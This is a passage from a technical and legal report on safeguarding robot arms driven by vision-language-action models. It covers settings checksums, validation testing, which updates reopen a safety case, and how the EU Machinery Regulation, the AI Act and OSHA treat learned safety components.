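### Protecting the settings

A monitor with flawless code is still dangerous if somebody enters a separation distance of 0.48 m instead of 1.48 m. Hartmann and colleagues describe Part 1's new rules for such settings, which include generating a checksum, a number computed from all the safety parameters. Changing any parameter almost certainly changes the checksum, so an inspector can see that it no longer matches the one in the validation record.

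Messages between the parts of the monitor also need protection. The standard requires countermeasures against corrupted data, delayed data, and masked messages, in which ordinary data is mistaken for a safety message. If the worker's position arrives 0.2 s late, a hand moving at 1.6 m/s may already be 0.32 m closer, so the logic has to check the age of each message.

The 2025 edition also requires the integrator to assess cyber threats and, where a threat could affect safety, to take measures such as user authentication and encrypted communication. According to KAN, the final drafts generally assumed that two security levels from IEC 62443, the standard for the security of industrial control systems, were adequate. Security Level 2, meant to resist deliberate attacks by simple means, applies to parts that can affect safety, for example by starting or stopping the robot or changing safety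 settings. Level 1, meant to protect against accidental or casual misuse, applies to the rest.

A VLA often runs on a networked computer that receives updates from outside. An attacker who took over this computer could send the arm any command, but the risk assessment already assumes that any command is possible. Access to the monitor's settings would be much worse, because the attacker could then remove the protection. The VLA's computer should therefore have no connection that lets it write to those settings. Even then, it probably needs Level 2 if it can start the robot.

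### Validation under ISO 13849-2

Validation shows whether the finished safety functions meet their specifications and required performance levels. Under ISO 13849-2, the validator, who should be independent of the design, follows a plan, analyses the design documents, and runs tests where analysis is not enough.

For the protective stop, the validator would place test objects at the edges and corners of the sensor's field and measure how long the arm takes to stop. The validator would then unplug the sensor, disconnect one channel, delay messages and stop the program that runs the logic. Each fault should lead to the specified reaction. Ding and colleagues' plan for their humanoid is a useful model because it covers interruptions at different points in the task, such as while the robot picks up or puts down the cube, with 20 to 30 trials each. It also includes repeated restarts and a count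 of unnecessary stops.

The VLA is a poor source of commands for these tests because it might not send a dangerous one while the test is running. The validator can replace it with a simple program that sends the worst commands the interface allows, such as full acceleration towards the test object, a sudden reversal, values far outside the permitted range, or nothing at all. If the arm stops correctly every time, the result also applies to the next VLA, because the test did not depend on the current one.

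Stopping distances need particular care because a VLA can interrupt its own movement in any posture. Part 1 specifies measurements at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum speed, load and extension, or 27 combinations if the manufacturer tests them all. Hartmann and colleagues note that this applies only to robots without safety functions that limit the stopping time or distance. A robot with such functions suits a VLA better because the integrator can rely on a monitored limit instead of estimating how the robot stops between the measured postures.

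The robot's manufacturer has to supply much of the data. The instruction handbook must now give the PL, SIL, PFH, diagnostic coverage and response times of each safety function. An integrator needs these figures for the particular arm to complete the calculation for the cell.

### A synthesised safety controller, 2020

Researchers have tried to automate parts of this work. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) presents a method that generates a safety controller's decision logic and verifies it. The example is a factory cell in which an operator, a robot arm and a spot welder work together. The original cell triggered an emergency stop whenever somebody came near the active welder or reached into the workbench while the machines were active.

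The researchers wanted more suitable reactions. If the operator and robot were both at the workbench, the robot should pause, then resume once the operator had left. If someone entered the wider area, the welder should switch off while the robot continued under speed and separation monitoring (SSM).

They modelled the cell as a Markov decision process, in which the controller chooses an action in each state and the next state follows with a given probability. Each hazard in the model could be inactive, active, mitigated, or active but undetected, for example because a range finder was faulty. Software then searched for a controller that met the safety requirements and performed well, and a model checker, which examines all the states a model can reach, verified the controller.

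This method shows that a cell's switching logic can be small enough to verify in full. For example, logic with five modes, three distance zones, a fault signal and a reset button would have only 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 combinations to check.

However, the proof holds for the real robot only if the model is accurate. In one part of the example, the analysts assumed that a harsh collision could happen only after exactly two of three listed events. If a single event could cause one, the verified controller might not prevent it. The model also lists the robot's activities, such as exchanging a workpiece or welding, but a VLA has no fixed list of activities. An integrator could still use the method for the safety modes, with "the arm may do anything" as the only activity. The sensors and the controller's hardware would need separate evidence.

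### A language model that interprets ISO 13849, 2026

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, used a language model to turn the standard into a rule that a computer can check. They told the model to act as a senior functional safety expert and extract quantities such as speeds, delays and braking distance. The resulting rule allows the robot to keep moving only if its distance d from a person satisfies

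d ≥ v_max T + 1.5 d_brake,

where v_max is the highest relative speed, T is the time from taking an image to making a decision, and d_brake is the robot's braking distance. The language model is used only during design. At runtime, two identical small computers detect people with neural networks, apply the rule and monitor each other.

The rule is unsafe for the arm at the bench. With the arm moving at 1.0 m/s, a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, a delay of 0.058 s and a braking distance of 0.20 m, the rule requires a separation of 0.45 m. The standard formula requires 0.99 m even without any margin for errors. The rule leaves out the 0.64 m that the person can cover while the arm is braking. A person who started 0.45 m away would reach the arm while it was still moving at about 0.7 m/s. Huang and colleagues do require that engineers verify the language model's output, and this example shows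 why that is necessary. It may also have mattered that they gave the model ISO 13849, which deals with reliability, rather than ISO 13855, which deals with distances.

The hardware tests are more informative. Over 10,000 cycles, the delay averaged 35 to 40 ms depending on the scene, and the longest was 57.66 ms. This is only the longest observed delay, though Huang and colleagues call it the worst-case execution time. From 10,000 cycles, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one cycle in 3,300 takes longer, which could still be one every two minutes.

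When faults were introduced deliberately, the system detected a hung AI processor in 2 ms and a drop in supply voltage in 38 ms. It took two seconds to detect a camera fault because the threshold was set long to avoid false alarms. Some repairs required a 40-second restart, during which the other computer was meant to continue monitoring.

Huang and colleagues describe the system as a path towards category 3 and PL d and do not claim full certification. They showed that inexpensive hardware can react quickly and detect several of its own faults. The function has no performance level yet because they report neither a PFH nor how often the networks miss people, and because two computers that run the same network will tend to miss the same people.

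### Which updates reopen the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If the argument for the bench never relies on how the VLA behaves, it still holds when the VLA is replaced. The table applies this test to some likely changes.

| Change | Effect on the safety case |
|---|---|
| New VLA weights with the same command format | Stands if the arm does not stop more often than assumed |
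| New instruction for the same brackets | Stands if the task is within the intended use |
| Retrained camera network that can only add stops | Stands |
| Heavier or sharper parts | Reopens the braking distances, load holding and contact limits |
| A new VLA output, such as control of gripping force | Reopens the hazard list |
| A higher speed limit, because the new VLA can work faster | Reopens the separation distance and contact limits |
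| New monitor code, sensor firmware or safety settings | Reopens every function that uses them |
| Moving the VLA onto the monitor's computer | Reopens the argument that the two are independent |

An update to a VLA can make the protective stop act more often, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the updated VLA sorts brackets faster but comes closer to the worker, so the stop acts every 10 s instead of every 30 s. The monitor still prevents dangerous movements, but the contactors now operate 720,000 times a year, and the factory has to replace them after 1.8 years instead of 5.4. A category 2 channel would need a test every 0.1 s. The integrator should therefore count the stops after each update and compare their frequency with the one assumed in the PFH calculation.

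Ferraro and colleagues quote a requirement that robot manufacturers provide instructions for any tests needed after hardware or software changes that can affect the safety-related functions. According to SICK, a significant change to an existing cell requires a new conformity assessment in Europe.

A VLA that keeps learning in operation could in principle also stay outside the safety case, as long as its commands pass through the same monitor and someone keeps counting the stops the monitor triggers. If the monitor itself kept learning, its validation would go out of date, and KAN notes that the final drafts of ISO 10218 did not support self-developing AI in safety functions.

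## How European and American law treat learned safety components

ISO 10218 and ISO 13849 are voluntary standards, so an integrator whose monitor fully complies with both may still not know whether the robot cell is legal. European law sets requirements that a machine must meet before it is sold or put into service, and it requires an outside assessor for some learned components. American federal law mostly regulates the employer, and no federal agency approves industrial robots before use.

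In Europe, the main duties fall on the cell's manufacturer, normally the integrator. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, also treats a factory as the manufacturer if it builds a cell for its own use.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Most of the essential health and safety requirements in the Machinery Regulation are short and general. For example, errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Manufacturers turn to standards for performance levels, separation distances and test methods.

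To create a harmonised standard, the European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write or adopt a standard, assesses the result, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the presumption of conformity). Manufacturers may use other methods, but they must then demonstrate that the machine meets the requirements.

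The presumption of conformity extends only as far as the standard's content. EN ISO 10218, the European edition of the robot standard, has no specific requirements for a detector trained to recognize people, so it is of limited help with one.

Both parts of EN ISO 10218:2025 became harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, when the Official Journal published *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026). According to IBF Solutions, an unresolved copyright question after a European Court of Justice judgment had put this step in doubt.

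The listing will last only about four and a half months because it falls under the Machinery Directive. The Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027, and the Commission's decision repeals the whole list from that day. The robot standard needs a new listing under the Regulation.

IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation*, last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the European Commission was still preparing its first list of standards harmonised under the Regulation. The Commission expected to publish the list before the end of the year and to include the vast majority of the standards harmonised under the Machinery Directive. EN ISO 10218:2025 will therefore probably be on the list, but perhaps with restrictions, which would mean that it gives no presumption of conformity with certain legal requirements.

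The European Commission's draft minutes of an April meeting, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), mention AI safety as an area where restrictions may be necessary. In October, the Commission showed sample restrictions for a standard on two-roll mills for plastics and rubber. They concerned protection against corrupted software and data, the reliability of control systems, and moving parts, all of which also matter for robots.

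If the list came late, the integrator could still build the cell to EN ISO 10218 but would have to show separately how it meets each legal requirement. Makers of scanners and safety controllers would have a bigger problem, because they may assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards.

### When an outside assessor is compulsory

A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU member state has authorised to assess products. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation determines when a manufacturer needs one.

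| Place in Annex I | Examples | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Part A | Safety components and built-in safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" | Always a notified body |
| Part B | Devices that detect people; logic units for safety functions | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards specific to the category that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
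| Not listed | An ordinary industrial robot cell | The manufacturer |

Items 5 and 6 of Part A concern "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensures safety functions. Item 5 covers safety components sold separately. Item 6 covers systems built into a machine, and the notified body assesses only those systems. If the integrator at the shared table bought a learned person detector that fell under item 5, its supplier would have to arrange the assessment. If the integrator trained the network and built it into the cell, the integrator would have to arrange the assessment under item 6.

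The manufacturer can choose among three procedures: the notified body examines a representative example of the product, approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system, or examines one particular machine. The last seems the most natural choice for a one-off cell.

The Regulation reserves Part A for products with a serious inherent risk that also meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risk. Both of these examples fit learned safety components well. The Commission can move a category to Part B if the conditions change.

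Certificates that notified bodies issued under the old Directive remain valid until they expire. However, the European Commission says that products with these certificates must also meet any new requirements that apply to them, and that a supplementary certificate can be limited to AI safety or cybersecurity.

### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

The Machinery Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also a person detector whose weights stay fixed once training ends. Almost every network that an integrator would consider for a protective stop has fixed weights.

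Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues for the broad reading, under which a system qualifies if its behaviour came from learning, no matter when it learned. That would include neural networks trained in advance and reinforcement learning policies frozen after training, because their behaviour is hard to predict even with fixed weights. Intertek sells AI assurance services, so it would gain from a rule that sends more products to outside assessors.

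The Regulation's wording gives some support to the narrow reading. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, and it refers to a machine's "learning phase". A frozen network has no further evolution to foresee. If the legislators had wanted to cover every trained network, they could also have written "using machine learning" without "self-evolving".

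But the narrow reading would leave items 5 and 6 with very little to cover. The Regulation prohibits a machine from changing its own settings or rules, including during the learning phase, if the changes could lead to hazardous situations. It would be very hard to show that a person detector that keeps learning on the factory floor could never make such a change. The reasons for putting a category in Part A also apply to frozen networks, since nobody has a standard method for verifying them.

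Four European industry associations found the scope of items 5 and 6 unclear. IBF Solutions says they represent makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials-handling equipment. In their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), they asked the Commission to delay the assessment rules until at least 24 months after its official guide to the Regulation had settled what the items mean. They warned that authorities and notified bodies would otherwise apply the rules inconsistently, and that manufacturers would struggle to choose a control architecture.

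The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) replied that Annex I is already clear. It describes the Regulation as requiring a notified body whenever AI is part of a safety function, which amounts to the broad reading. It also opposed tying the rules to the guide, because nobody knew when it would be ready. The guide was still unfinished in April 2026 and will not be binding, so a court may eventually have to decide which reading is correct.

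The answer matters most for networks that integrators build into their own cells. A person detector sold separately is in Part B even on the narrow reading, because Part B covers all protective devices that detect people. Its maker could avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, states that the Regulation has no harmonised standards for AI yet. The Commission set a 20 January 2026 deadline for the first new standards, including ones for self-evolving machinery, but the standards bodies did not finish all the work in time. A frozen detector sold separately would therefore probably need a notified body under either reading.

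A network that the integrator trains and builds into the robot is not a separate product, so it probably does not fall under Part B. On the narrow reading, the integrator could assess it alone. Planning for a notified body would be safer until somebody settles the question.

### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the EU adopted in 2024, has its own category of "high-risk" systems. These systems must meet requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, among other things. A learned component of a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and machinery law requires a third-party assessment.

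The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain both conditions. One of their examples of a safety component is a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a stop to prevent injury. Under the draft, every category in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation meets the second condition, including those in Part B, even if the manufacturer could use harmonised standards to avoid a notified body. A separately sold person detector would therefore be high-risk whether or not frozen networks count as self-evolving. The Commission issued this draft for consultation before the law changed in July 2026.

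The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has been in force since 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Under Section A, a high-risk system in a machine would have had to meet the requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act still determines which systems are high-risk, but the technical requirements for those in machines will come from the Machinery Regulation.

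The Commission has to write these requirements in delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an unofficial guide that reproduces the relevant articles, shows that the new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those for quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The rules must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within two months, or four if either extends the period.

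Until harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act. The draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 may be useful technical guidance, but following it would not by itself create a presumption of conformity.

The main argument for the change is that it avoids a double assessment. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should no longer have to assess a learned safety component under the AI Act and then again as part of the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. The German machine builders' association VDMA had campaigned against such "double regulation", arguing in plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* that machinery law already regulated safety strictly, including the use of AI.

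Even supporters of the move doubted it would simplify much. During the negotiations, VDMA complained that lawmakers had added complicated new provisions to the plan, and said it would rather keep the original rules than accept a halfway solution. The delegated acts will determine how much work manufacturers save.

The main objection is that protection could be weaker between the start of the Machinery Regulation on 20 January 2027 and the start of the detailed AI requirements, which may not apply until August 2028, about 18 months later. Under the AI Act's original timetable, all its rules would have applied by 2 August 2027, leaving a gap of about six months. The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk rules for other regulated products to August 2028, so machinery is no further behind than those products.

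ETUC argued against delay in its reply to the industry associations, which addressed their request and not the Omnibus. ETUC said that postponing the rules would also postpone the safety that people need when they work with these machines. It also warned that buyers would later find it almost impossible to tell which machines met the higher requirements.

The Omnibus did not grant the postponement the industry associations wanted. Notified bodies must still assess the systems in items 5 and 6 from January 2027. ETUC points out that they can do so without harmonised standards, because their accreditation authorities check their procedures against the state of the art, confirm that their staff are competent, and have them demonstrate their methods on test models.

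The gap is therefore mostly a lack of detail. A notified body that examines a hand detector in 2027 can ask how many training images show gloved hands, but it will have few specific legal requirements to compare the answer with, so two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about the same network. This would continue if the Commission missed the 2028 deadline.

### What the law requires for the arm at the table

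If a conventional monitor can stop the arm whatever the VLA commands, the VLA probably stays outside items 5 and 6, because it sorts brackets and does not ensure a safety function. The integrator can then assess the cell without a notified body.

The AI Act defines a safety component more broadly, to include a component whose failure endangers people even if the developer never meant it to protect anyone. The Commission's draft gives the example of energy-saving software in a gas appliance, which counts as a safety component if the appliance's design lets a software failure produce carbon monoxide. A VLA with no independent monitor would clearly meet this test, because a bad command could drive the gripper into the worker.

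A monitor that catches every dangerous command should take the VLA outside the definition, because the test in the draft is what a failure would do in the product as a whole. This is an inference, since the draft gives no example with an independent safety system. Even if the VLA met the definition, it would probably not be classed as high-risk, because Annex I of the Machinery Regulation does not list ordinary robot cells.

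Some requirements could still apply to the VLA if its behaviour counts as self-evolving, because they cover the machine's whole control system. The European Union requires that such a system not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A safety-rated motion limit can enforce the movement space, but the task is harder to enforce. The integrator could restrict the instructions the worker may enter, but the VLA could still misinterpret them, as OpenVLA often did in Darwish and colleagues' tests. Keeping other objects out of the robot's reach would help more.

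Where relevant, the machine must also communicate to operators, in a way they understand, what it is going to do and why. A VLA that outputs only the next short sequence of movements does not provide this. A display could show the current instruction, but the worker still would not know which way the arm is about to swing.

The requirements are much stricter for a neural network that decides when the arm stops. On the broad reading, a notified body has to assess it. The manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. A network that makes 30 decisions a second for 2,000 hours a year makes 216 million decisions, so the manufacturer would have to work out how much to record about each. For all safety software, including conventional programs, the Regulation requires a log of uploaded versions that goes back five years. The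 industry associations complained that manufacturers had no information on what the authorities would expect in such a log.

A network that can only add stops to those triggered by a certified scanner is a less obvious case. The integrator can leave it out of the performance level calculation, but its legal status also depends on its purpose. Under the definition in the European Union's Omnibus, a component fulfils a safety function if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people. The European Commission would look for that intention in the instructions, technical documentation and advertising.

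If the integrator describes the extra camera as protection for the worker's hands, the network is probably a safety component, even though the calculation relies only on the scanner for protection. If the camera only slows the arm early so that the scanner triggers fewer stops, the integrator has a better case for calling it a productivity feature. The same distinction could apply to a failure detector, depending on whether it is meant to catch badly sorted brackets or dangerous movements.

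Replacing the VLA should not normally require a new assessment of the cell. The Machinery Regulation requires one after a "substantial modification", a change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also make further protection necessary, such as a new protective device that requires changes to the existing safety controls. Updating the VLA's weights while leaving the monitor unchanged would rarely meet all these conditions. The factory could become the legal manufacturer of the modified cell if it used the new VLA to pick up heavy castings and had to add a load-holding function.

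### Voluntary standards and OSHA in the United States

ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American edition of ISO 10218, is voluntary, but a buyer can make it binding on an integrator through the purchase contract. The United States has no equivalent of the presumption of conformity for robots, and no general federal rule requires an outside body to assess a learned safety component before an employer uses it.

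The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces U.S. federal workplace safety law. Its rules bind employers, not robot makers, and it has no standard specific to robots. Its general machine-guarding rule, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires employers to protect workers from hazards such as moving parts at the point where a machine does its work. Some states enforce their own rules, which must be at least as effective as OSHA's.

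If no specific rule covers a hazard, OSHA can rely on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. This clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation, OSHA has to show that:

- a hazard existed in the workplace
- the employer or its industry recognised the hazard
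- the hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm
- the employer had a feasible way to remove or reduce it

A voluntary standard can serve as evidence for several of these points. R15.06 covers the danger of an arm trapping someone, which helps to show that the industry recognises the hazard, and it describes speed and separation monitoring, which helps to show that a remedy is feasible. OSHA cannot penalise an employer under the clause merely for departing from R15.06. An employer who followed the standard would have a useful defence but no immunity, especially if it knew about a hazard that the standard does not address.

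These rules do not distinguish between a frozen network and one that is still learning. If a trained detector missed a worker's gloved hand and the robot arm crushed it, OSHA could ask what the employer knew about the detector's weaknesses. Published tests, such as those by Kurzidem and colleagues, would make it hard to argue that the industry was unaware of the problem. The employer might also have to explain why it relied on the network if a certified scanner could have triggered the stop.
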